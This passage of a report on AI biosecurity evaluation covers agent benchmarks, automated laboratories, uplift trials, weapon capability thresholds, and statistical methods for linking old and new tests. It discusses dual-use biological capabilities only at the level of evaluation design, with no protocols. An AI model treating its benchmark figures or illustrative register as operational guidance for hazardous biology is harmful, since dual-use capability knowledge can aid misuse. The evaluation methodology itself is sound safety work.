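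| Language models operate biological AI models | Evaluators can test each model separately | The combination completes tasks that neither model completes alone |
| Robots do laboratory work | A person does each step by hand, and attempts are scarce | Laboratories run models' designs with little human handling |
| Web search includes AI answers | The comparison group works without AI | Comparison groups improve from one trial to the next |
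| Concern extends to trained people and novel threats | The user is a novice following a known method | Developers set thresholds that their existing tests do not cover |

### From written answers to agents

When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were "essentially chat interfaces", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). They can now browse the web, run code and work through many steps without help. An agent can also check and redo its work before submitting it, which a model answering a written question usually cannot do.

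*ABC-Bench*, published in June 2026, makes a good case for testing agents directly. Its researchers, mostly from SecureBio, gave eight models a programming environment and three tasks: designing DNA fragments, solving a dual-use sequence-design problem, and writing a program for a laboratory robot. Each model attempted each task in ten separate runs, and a program marked the results against fixed criteria.

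The researchers also recruited biologists, who were required to have a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of programming in Python. These experts spent 175 hours on the tasks in total. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI.

| Task | Experts' average | Range of models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| DNA fragments | 33% (12 experts) | 70–100% |
| Dual-use sequence design | 22% (13 experts) | 39–78% |
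| Robot programming | 20% (9 experts) | 51–100% |

Every model with a score beat the median expert. But only four of the eight models have a usable score on the dual-use task, because the others refused all or nearly all attempts. Three Claude models also refused more than half their attempts at the fragment task, so their scores on it are less reliable.

The measured gap between models and experts is probably larger than the real one. A biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, but these experts had to write code. Several made coding errors, even though the researchers corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before scoring. Part of the gap may therefore come from the test's format, which suits language models better than biologists.

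The researchers tested whether the robot programs would work in a real laboratory by having OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for joining pieces of DNA. A human assistant gave the model the manufacturer's instructions for a standard kit, photographs of the robot and details of the samples, and passed back the error message when a program failed to run. All three experiments produced the correct DNA.

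The simulated version of the task had suggested a lower success rate. The researchers think this is because the model did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning error messages until the program ran. The model consistently fixed each error after seeing the message once. A test without that exchange could easily underestimate what a model and a patient user can do together. But three attempts are too few to tell how large the underestimate was, since the true success rate could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level.

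The agent software that connects a model to its tools can also change the model's score. *BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of model and agent software on 111 problems that involve interpreting experimental data. Claude Opus 5 scored 50% with Anthropic's own software, Claude Code, and 45% and 43% with two alternatives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 37% with Claude Code and 45% with one of those alternatives. No single choice of software is best for every model, so an evaluator who tries only one could underestimate a model.

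Refusals explain some of these differences because they meant that each combination attempted a different set of problems. In one category, Opus 4.8 scored 100% with one kind of software and 58% with another, partly because with the first it refused problems that it tried and got wrong with the second. If refusals count as failures, Grok 4.6 moves ahead of Opus 5, by 44.1% to 42.3%.

BioSecBench-Function also tests whether a model can tell when it needs more data, which many question sets leave out. On one problem, the data were inconclusive and the correct response was to wait for another experiment. Opus 5 failed all eight of its attempts, although it often named the missing experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna, among the weakest models overall, correctly waited in five of six attempts. Scores on the benchmark have plenty of room to rise, but LatchBio, the company that made it, deliberately chose problems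 that agents had failed, so the scores are likely to understate how well agents handle routine analysis.

An evaluator can check whether an older question set has this problem by running it on the same models with and without tools. If tools raise scores sharply or change the ranking of the models, the scores without tools no longer support a claim about people who have them.

### Language models that operate biological AI models

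Biological AI models have been hard for non-specialists to use. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a protein in AlphaFold's public database and struggling to make sense of the results. While most people had this difficulty, evaluators could reasonably test language models and biological AI models separately, because a novice could get advice from a chatbot but would find it hard to use a specialised design model.

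Agents weaken that assumption. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Transformer that he expects people to send biology questions to agents, which will run several specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that Claude has already autonomously designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory tests confirmed some of its designs.

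Testing a language model and a biological model separately cannot show how well they work together. A protein benchmark measures the biological model's predictions, and a question set measures the language model's knowledge. Neither tests whether the language model would choose a suitable tool, give it the right input and detect errors in the output. Evaluators need tasks that include the tools, like those in ABLE, the protein-design suite whose tasks GPT-5.5 often refused.

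Even these tasks cover only the tools available on the day of the test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the leading tools the survey classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. A language model can therefore become more capable after its release, without being changed itself, because someone publishes a better tool for it to use. Evaluation reports should list the tools the model had, so that readers can tell when an important new one is missing.

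Biological AI models can also change after release. Some developers leave hazardous data out of training, then use a low test score as evidence that the model lacks the corresponding ability. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect humans, but other researchers later restored a modest amount of the related ability. The low score may have been valid for the released model, but it did not justify a claim about every version people could make from it.

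A similar problem affects language models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use the missing information when someone supplied it, and an agent with web access might find it on its own.

Leaving out data may still be worthwhile, because Evo 2 regained only a modest ability and restoring it takes skill and effort that some attackers lack. But testing the released model alone cannot show how much harder leaving out data makes misuse.

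### Automated laboratories

People who expect hands-on skill to limit misuse usually assume that a person will do the laboratory work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), Smith, Wong and colleagues tested a setup where robots did most of it. OpenAI's GPT-5 directed experiments at an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to find a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making proteins outside living cells, a common and harmless technique.

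GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The detailed results cover only 29,527 mixtures, tested in six rounds on 480 plates, so the larger totals probably include additional runs. The best mixture produced protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published method ($698), and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

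People still did a good deal of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols and prepared and loaded the materials. GPT-5 wrote in its notes that repeats of the same mixture were giving very different results, and the staff changed the stock solutions to fix this. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the web, data-analysis software and the paper describing the best published method. But the staff had also just improved two of the main ingredients, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

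Smith and colleagues compared their GPT-5 result with a published one, but did not test scientists or an ordinary optimisation program in the same laboratory. The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can direct thousands of experiments, but weak evidence that it does this better than the alternatives.

GPT-5's low error rate also depended on a program that rejected designs the robots could not run. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors, but that count excludes the rejected designs. Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail this check. An evaluator who scored GPT-5's designs without the checking program would have found more errors than the laboratory did.

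Automation also changes how many attempts someone can make. Each plate in this study held 78 different mixtures. If each of a model's proposals had only a 1% chance of working, a test that marked one answer would give the model an expected score of 1%. The chance that at least one of 78 independent proposals would work is much higher:

1 − 0.99⁷⁸ = 54%.

This advantage depends on recognising a success quickly. That was easy here because the protein glows, so a machine could measure how much each mixture had produced. Where measuring success takes weeks or needs a specialist, the score for a single attempt is still informative.

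It is unclear how far the result extends to other laboratory work. In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the experiment covered one protein and one production system and required human oversight. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, they detected nine, and only six reached high levels. OpenAI also said that the results might have biosecurity implications, which it would assess under its safety framework.

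Robots have begun to do work that depends more on manual skill. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a system called BioMARS used AI models and a two-armed robot to culture cells, with results comparable to those of manual work. Cell culture is one of the tasks that novices in the Active Site trial had to learn for themselves. Once a machine can do such a task for people, a novice's success rate by hand applies only to those without access to the machine.

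### When the comparison group also has AI

Search engines now show AI-written answers at the top of their results, so someone in the internet-only group of an uplift study may read one without choosing to use AI.

Uplift can appear to shrink when people in the internet group get AI help through search. Suppose 10% of people would succeed at a task without AI and 30% would succeed with it, an uplift of 3×. If a quarter of the internet group in effect gets the full benefit of AI through search, that group's success rate rises to 15% and measured uplift falls to 2×. If half the group does, measured uplift is only 1.5×, even though the model under test is just as helpful in every case.

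The right comparison depends on the question. To learn how much AI has added to what people could do before, researchers need a comparison group with no AI. To decide whether to release a new model, a developer may prefer to compare it with the AI already available. If two studies report "uplift over the internet" but mean different things by it, readers could mistake a change in the comparison for a change in the models.

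Evaluators can look for this problem in participants' browsing records and in the comparison group's scores. If similar people do better on the same task each year without being given AI, search has probably become more helpful. Keeping AI out altogether takes effort. *ABC-Bench*, for example, took screenshots of experts' work and compared their answers with those from AI models.

Questions can go out of date for the same reason. Ackerman and colleagues kept some prompts because they were hard to answer without AI, but a search engine that writes its own summaries may now answer some of them. A model could then get the same score as before while adding less to what users can already find.

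### From known weapons to novel ones

Most of the evaluations described so far test whether a model could help a novice do something experts already know how to do. Anthropic calls the corresponding capability threshold CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, defines it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers weapons that people have developed before.

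A separate threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a model at this level as one that could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of such weapons.

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. Its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than for previous models. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities in July 2026, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

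Older tests become less useful to a developer once it has accepted that its models can help novices with known weapons and has put safeguards in place. Another high score on a troubleshooting test will not change its decision, even if scores on that test could still rise a lot. The same test could still be useful to a developer whose models might be below CB-1.

Existing tests are also a poor fit for CB-2. Evaluators can mark questions about known methods against the published literature, but they have no answer key for something nobody has made. Knowing established methods may not be enough for novel work, either. In *ABC-Bench*, models did best on the two tasks with well-documented methods and worst on the dual-use task, which has no published method. This is only weak evidence that novel work requires a different ability, because many models refused the dual-use task.

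Developers have few suitable tests, so they rely heavily on specialists' judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably had not crossed CB-2. But it notes that the conclusion rested mostly on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no sign that outsiders had checked the decision, or that Anthropic had added a new automated test for CB-2 since May.

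The reviewers thought an existing test, an RNA design task, might have underestimated Mythos 5.1. Human participants had two to three hours and the model had a million tokens. At the reviewers' prices, the human time cost $300–750 and the tokens cost $50, although the model could also use a specialised processor. They recommended giving the model more computing time or showing how its score changed with computing time.

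A change in the wording of a threshold can also require a new test. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", a change it regards as a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording covers only models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development.

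Whatever its purpose, the change in wording matters for validity because it changes the natural test from an uplift trial with trained teams to a comparison between the model and the best specialists. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but that it had not crossed CB-2. The two conclusions are consistent under the new wording, because a model can help experts a great deal without being able to replace them. Under the old wording, the same finding would have been stronger evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

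Trained people also benefit from AI in different ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Specialists working in their own field may mainly gain speed. A trial that records only whether people succeed would miss this gain in speed if the specialists would have succeeded without AI.

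Ratios can mislead when groups start from very different levels. Suppose AI raises novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a trained team's from 20% to 30%. The novices' uplift is 5× and the team's is 1.5×. But in every 1,000 attempts, AI would add four successes among novices and 100 among trained teams. Novices would have to make 25 times as many attempts as trained teams for AI to add the same number of successes. Developers therefore need results for each group, along with an estimate of how many people in it might make an attempt.

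### Forecasts that models overtook

Even specialists can find it hard to predict when models will reach a given level and what that will mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change that probability.

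The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Models had probably also reached another level in the survey, on long written questions about biological threats.

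Experts underestimated how quickly models were improving, but it is less clear that the risk had therefore risen to 1.5%. People who thought this result was at least five years away may have assumed that a model capable of it would also have many other abilities, such as reliably guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The Active Site trial later found that the models that reached it in 2025 did not clearly have that ability.

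The forecasts Parry and colleagues collected for that trial are consistent with this explanation. By then o3 had passed the virology milestone, yet the median estimate of a similar risk in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, and some people in the later one may not have known about o3's result. Even so, there is no sign that forecasters thought the risk had increased fivefold once models reached the milestone. Evaluators who use expert forecasts to set a threshold should ask the experts again when a model crosses it.

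### Whether the physical work has become easier

Sceptics can accept most of these changes and still doubt that the risk has grown much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that AI mainly helps with digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers. It finds no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then confirmed in a laboratory.

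The automated experiments also depended on resources that few people have. GPT-5 used a company's robots, supplies and trained staff. In the ABC-Bench experiments, the model had a working robot, a standard kit and a person to help. Robots can replace some manual skill, but someone still has to get access to them, obtain materials and deal with problems the software cannot detect.

Another sceptical argument is that a lack of skill may not be what prevents most attacks. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, killed five people. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that people with the necessary skills do not necessarily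 want to carry out an attack.

The argument about motive explains the past better than it predicts the future. It shows that few trained biologists want to carry out an attack. But AI could give skills to people who already want to carry one out, and we can't infer how many such people there are from the number of biology doctorates.

The argument about physical work is stronger. If laboratory work is still the main obstacle, trials of hands-on work have aged less than question sets, and the Active Site results remain relevant to people who work by hand. A trial that let some participants send work to an automated laboratory could show how much of the obstacle remains for people with access to one.

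## Replacing a test and keeping the record comparable

Evaluators have to replace a test once it no longer separates models or matches how people use them. The new test will usually be harder, so scores on it will be lower. If one model scored 54% on the old test and the next model scores 31% on the new one, nobody can tell from those scores whether ability has risen. Linking solves this by placing both tests on one scale, but it only works if the tests have something in common.

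A revision that only removes questions is the easiest to link. Evaluators who saved every model's answer to every question can recalculate the old scores on the remaining questions without running any model again. If SecureBio only removed questions from the Virology Capabilities Test in July 2026, recalculating would give an exact score for GPT-5.5 on the revised test, instead of a range from 45% to 60%.

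### Shared items and shared models

Evaluators can link a test that has new questions to the old test by including some of the old questions in it or by running the same models on both.

Human exams often rely on shared items because few people can sit two full exams. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that language models do not get tired or improve with practice, so evaluators can run the same models on everything. They split one benchmark into 50 parts, estimated question difficulty separately for each part, and linked the parts using more than 3,000 models that had answered every question.

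| | Shared items | Shared models |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The questions are as hard as before | The models have not changed, and evaluators test them in the same way |
| When it fails | Questions leak, or every new model passes them | Developers withdraw or alter models, or too few models score in the middle of both tests |
| Main precaution | Keep the shared questions private | Run the new test before old models disappear |

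Leaked questions make progress look faster than it is. New models can answer them from memory, so these questions seem easy compared with the rest of the new test. Because the linking calculation treats their difficulty as unchanged, it places every result from the new test too high on the old scale.

Shared questions are also useless for linking tests if every new model passes them. For biology benchmarks, the best linking items would be the harder tasks that Ellison and colleagues found still distinguish between models, once specialists had checked those tasks. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) chooses reusable linking items by requiring that at least one reference model succeed on each item between 20% and 80% of the time.

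Old models are harder to keep than old questions. A developer can withdraw a closed model at any time, and outsiders then can't run it on a new test. Evaluators can keep open-weight models indefinitely, but these may be weaker than the leading closed models or refuse different questions.

Shared models also need scores well away from 0% and 100% on both tests. If every old model fails the new test and every new model passes the old one, their scores provide almost no information about how the two scales correspond. Evaluators should therefore introduce the replacement before the old test is saturated.

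### The mean-sigma formulas

Item response theory does not fix a zero point or a unit for ability, so separate analyses of two tests produce different scales. A straight line converts one to the other:

θ_old = *A*θ_new + *B*.

The mean-sigma method chooses *A* and *B* so that the shared items have the same average difficulty and the same spread after conversion:

*A* = σ_old / σ_new and *B* = μ_old − *A*μ_new.

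Here μ is the shared items' mean difficulty on each scale and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.0 on the old scale, and they are −0.3 and 0.8 on the new one. Then

*A* = 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25

*B* = 0.5 − 1.25 × (−0.3) = 0.875.

A model at 1.6 on the new scale is therefore at 1.25 × 1.6 + 0.875 = 2.875 on the old scale. The formula also works in reverse, so a developer's threshold of 2.0 on the old scale becomes (2.0 − 0.875) / 1.25 = 0.9 on the new scale. To link through shared models, evaluators use the same formulas with the models' abilities in place of the items' difficulties.

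The conversion is least certain for models far from the shared items' average. The model in the example is 1.9 units above that average on the new scale. If *A* were really 1.15 and the averages still matched, the model would be at 0.5 + 1.15 × 1.9 = 2.685, 0.19 lower than before. A model at the average would stay at 0.5 whatever the value of *A*. Evaluators usually care most about the strongest models, so some of the shared items should be hard enough to challenge them.

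Errors can also build up over several replacements. If each link overstates *A* by 5%, four links together overstate it by 22%. Evaluators can check for this buildup by running a few models on three or more generations of the test.

### Finding a shared item that has drifted

To check whether a shared item has become easier or harder, an evaluator converts its new difficulty to the old scale. Suppose an item had a difficulty of 1.0 on the old test and −0.7 on the new one. The converted value is 1.25 × (−0.7) + 0.875 = 0, so the item has become one unit easier relative to the other shared items. If the standard error of this difference is 0.3, the change is more than three standard errors and is unlikely to be chance. A cut-off of two standard errors would be too low, because about one in 20 unchanged items would exceed it by chance.

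An item that has drifted also affects *A* and *B*, which can hide some of the drift. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) addresses this problem when comparing the same questions in different languages. It aligns the scales using only the quarter of questions whose difficulty rankings are most stable, then looks for changes in individual items. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) selects questions that behave alike across model families, repeating the selection three times. It uses these questions for scoring, but evaluators could select linking items in the same way.

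A few drifting items may do little harm. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) notes that the shared items need to be stable only as a group, so an item that has become easier can offset one that has become harder. Leaks don't cancel out because they all make items easier. If most of the shared items leaked, their difficulties would shift together, and the few sound items would seem to have become harder. If linking the tests through shared items places new models much higher than linking them through shared models does, the items have probably leaked.

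Items can also become easier because newer models have learned the subject. Evaluators cannot distinguish this from a leak using the statistics alone, so they need to test the models on reworded versions of the same questions.

Estimates of question difficulty may become less accurate with age even when no one suspects a leak. Li and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions in a science benchmark from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then used those estimates to measure the ability of 322 later models. At their strictest setting, the average error in ability was 0.126 units, compared with 0.084 when they divided the models at random. Leaving out an entire family of models raised the error only to 0.091.

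### How many shared models a link needs

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines two real changes of test. One was METR's revision of its "time horizon" measure, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Seven models had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the line from old results to new ones was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Joining the two records by simply shifting one of them would have made part of this change look like faster progress.

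The other comparison used six models that had taken both MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 when Costa converted scores to log odds but 1.31 with raw percentages, so the choice of scale determined whether a simple shift seemed enough. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 to 31 shared models, if they varied as much as the models in these comparisons. Fewer would be enough if evaluators chose models from across the whole range of scores. The models in Reflection AI's comparison on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test would be poorly suited to linking two tests, because their scores are so close together.

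### Epoch AI's combined scale

Shared models can also link dozens of benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope, α, is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when *C* equals *D*. The equation resembles the two-parameter model, but it describes an AI model's overall benchmark score instead of its answer to one question.

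Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. The method still works because some of the same models were tested on different benchmarks. A model tested only on old benchmarks can be compared with one tested only on new ones if other models were tested on some of each. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

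Epoch AI maintains a version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and shows why percentage-point gains are hard to compare across benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but rising from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

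Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the questions. For example, 43% of the questions in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, were faulty, so a raw score of 40% becomes 0.40 / 0.57 = 70%. If a model has taken both the original and the corrected version, only its score on the corrected one counts. This avoids counting the same ability twice, but it links the two versions through other benchmarks rather than directly through the models that took both.

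The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. This is often a good approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The results also depend on which benchmarks the method includes. Splitting one benchmark into two would give it twice the weight, because the calculation uses overall scores. New benchmarks may seem harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.

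Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's index value can change when new results arrive, even if nobody has tested that model again. A developer that set a threshold on an index like this would need to record which version of the index it used.

None of the 59 benchmarks appears to be a biological misuse test, so the index cannot track that ability directly. Ho and colleagues suggest that people with particular interests should fit the equation to their own choice of benchmarks. A biology version would need scores from many models on several of the same tests. Epoch AI requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which would be hard to achieve for models that refuse many of the questions.

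### One scale does not mean one construct

The mean-sigma formulas give values for *A* and *B* for any two tests with shared models, even a virology test and a mathematics test. The converted scores may look reasonable because models tend to improve at both. For example, Ai2 found a correlation of −0.89 between WMDP scores and general reasoning, where WMDP was scored so that lacking hazardous knowledge counted as success. Models that reason better therefore tend to know more of the hazardous material.

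A developer could use this relationship to replace WMDP with a reasoning test, and the record might continue without a visible break. But the relationship would probably overestimate the WMDP score of a model trained on filtered data, such as O'Brien and colleagues' model.

Evaluators can check for this problem by calculating *A* and *B* separately for groups such as open and closed models, or models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. If the values differ by more than chance would explain, the link is not valid for every group. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an extreme case. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract reasoning puzzles but near chance on very hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can put people and models in the right order on both kinds of test, so the post uses four scales.

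Even if the link is the same in every group, evaluators have to compare the content of the questions. A troubleshooting test and a planning test might rank all current models in the same order, but the next model might improve at only one of the two.

### Correlates of uplift

Linking benchmarks to one another cannot show how much a model helps people. SecureBio proposes also linking them to human trials by looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that track the uplift measured in trials. The term comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an immune measurement, such as an antibody level, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people.

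Researchers would first record how trial participants use AI and identify where a model's advice solved or caused a problem. They would then find or write benchmark tasks that test the same point. If models that gave better help in the trial also do better on these tasks, evaluators could run the tasks on each new model to estimate its uplift. SecureBio expects this to cost about a tenth as much as another trial, and thinks a few well-designed trials could support much cheaper regular monitoring.

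Evaluators could start with the Active Site trial, whose transcripts include wrong advice about cloning materials. They could put the participants' questions to newer models and have specialists mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A better answer would show that a newer model avoids that mistake, but not what the participant would have asked or done next. The transcripts are also a poor way to compare the original models, because participants chose which model to use and some may have switched only when they were stuck.

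Medicine has long used surrogate outcomes, measurements that stand in for the result patients care about. Blood pressure is a fairly good surrogate for stroke, since several kinds of drug that lower it also prevent strokes. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a bad surrogate for death. They predicted death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found in 1989 that patients taking these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

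A surrogate therefore has to predict the outcome, and treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the outcome more. Researchers check the second condition by comparing many treatments across many trials. For correlates of uplift, each AI model is a separate treatment, so researchers need an uplift estimate for each model. The Active Site trial did not provide these separate estimates.

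The number of models needed to detect a correlation between benchmark scores and uplift depends on how strong the correlation is. The figures below are for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The last column assumes that half the variation in measured uplift between models is due to chance.

| True correlation between score and uplift | Models needed if trials measured uplift exactly | Models needed if half the variation is chance |
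|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 42 |

The last column is more realistic. With 77 people using each model and a success rate like the one for cell culture, the standard error of the success rate is about 5 percentage points. If the models' true success rates also had a standard deviation of 5 points, half the variance in the measured rates would be due to chance.

At a correlation of 0.8, six trials with four models each would be just enough. Each trial would need about 385 people, including a comparison group, for a total of about 2,300. That is 15 times as many as in the Active Site trial, and it would cost about $29 million if the cost per person stayed the same. At METR's proposed rate of one trial every six months, the six trials would take about three years. SecureBio's "small number" of trials could therefore be enough only if each trial compared several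 models.

Even then, detecting a correlation is easier than making a useful prediction. A 95% prediction interval from a straight line fitted to three models extends about 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with 2.3 for ten models. Researchers should also use the earlier trials to predict the results of the last one, because a relationship that fits old data may not hold for new models.

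The relationship between task scores and uplift might not hold for new kinds of AI, just as a surrogate that works for one class of drug may fail for another. Tasks that predicted uplift from a chatbot might not predict uplift from an agent that runs the software itself. Developers could also train models on the benchmark tasks, which might raise scores without making the models more helpful to novices. For now, a high score could justify precautions while a trial is under way, but a low score does not rule out uplift.

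### Versions, held-out items and old models

A test's version number should change whenever its makers change anything that could affect scores, including the answer key, the grader and the time limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) is a good example from a reasoning benchmark. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best person to the median person, and raised the maximum score per level from 1.0 to 1.15 times that baseline, so the same performance could receive a different score. The log gives the date and lists new version codes for individual games.

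Along with the version of the test, Costa lists the model, the prompts or agent software, the computing budget, the grader and the date as part of the record. For biological tests, evaluators should add how they counted refusals. If they save the full answers as well as the scores, they can apply a new grader to old models' answers without running the models again.

Held-out items are questions that test makers never publish. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard held-out ones, the public ones have probably leaked into its training data. Small sets can reveal only large leaks. With 100 questions of each kind, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 7 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 14 points could be chance. SecureBio also recommends canary strings, distinctive text that test makers place in their files. Developers can search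 for these strings to keep the files out of training data, and a model that reproduces one has probably seen the test.

Held-out questions become less secure each time evaluators send them to a developer's service. Test makers could divide them into batches, use each batch for a limited number of releases, and reserve one to check the next replacement test. The shared items that link the old and new tests should come from the private questions, since a leak of those items would affect the whole later record.

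When a new test is ready, evaluators should run it on as many old models as they can, starting with those that developers are about to withdraw. They also need to check that each old model is still the same, because a developer can change the model it provides under an existing name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to detect such changes. A simpler check is to repeat part of the old test and compare the answers with the saved ones, allowing for normal variation between runs.

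Old models may also score higher with newer tools. To link the old and new tests, evaluators should run an old model on both with the same tools and settings, so that no one mistakes a change in tools for a difference between the tests. To estimate what people could do with the model today, they should run it again with current tools and report that result separately.

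## Scheduling re-assessment and acting on it

A replacement test starts to go out of date as soon as evaluators begin using it, so they need to decide in advance when to check it again. They can keep these decisions in a register, a table that lists each evaluation with the claim it supports and the date of its last validation. Each entry also needs a fixed review date, a list of events that force an earlier review, an owner, and a default action for the developer to take if nobody renews the evidence before it lapses.

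### An illustrative register

The register below belongs to an imaginary developer, and all its dates, scores and limits are illustrative.

| | Question benchmark | Agent task | Human trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A model that scores below 40% cannot troubleshoot virology work well enough to help a novice | A model that succeeds in under 20% of attempts cannot run biological design tools for an unskilled user | The models in the trial less than doubled novices' success at harmless laboratory tasks |
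| Last validation | 1 June 2026 | 1 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Fixed review | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every 12 months |
| Trigger for early review | A model scores 26%, or specialists find faults in 5% of sampled questions | New tools raise an unchanged model's score by 10 points | New models score 15 points higher than the trial's models on matched benchmark tasks |
| Action | Recheck the questions and start building a harder test | Retest all current models with the new tools | Have specialists mark new models' answers to participants' questions, and plan a new trial |
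| Owner | Head of biology testing | Head of agent testing | Head of human studies |
| Default if evidence lapses | No rule-outs from this test | No rule-outs from this test | Stronger safeguards stay on |

Suppose the developer finishes a new model on 1 October 2026. It scores 30% on the question benchmark, which is below the limit of 40% but above the trigger of 26%. Specialists therefore recheck the questions, and the team starts building a harder test. On the agent task, the model succeeds in 12% of attempts with the usual tools and 24% with a protein-design program that came out in September. The 12-point gain forces an early review. Since 24% is also above this task's limit, the developer can't use the task to rule out the ability.

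No event has triggered a re-assessment of the human trial, but its evidence lapsed on 1 September. The developer therefore can't cite the trial as a reason to release the new model without stronger safeguards. Without a fixed expiry date, the developer might have kept citing it, because nothing else had drawn attention to its age.

The owners in the register are roles rather than named people, so an entry still has an owner after someone leaves. Reorganisations can also make ownership unclear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. Outsiders could settle such questions more easily if developers published the role responsible for each evaluation.

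### Choosing dates and triggers

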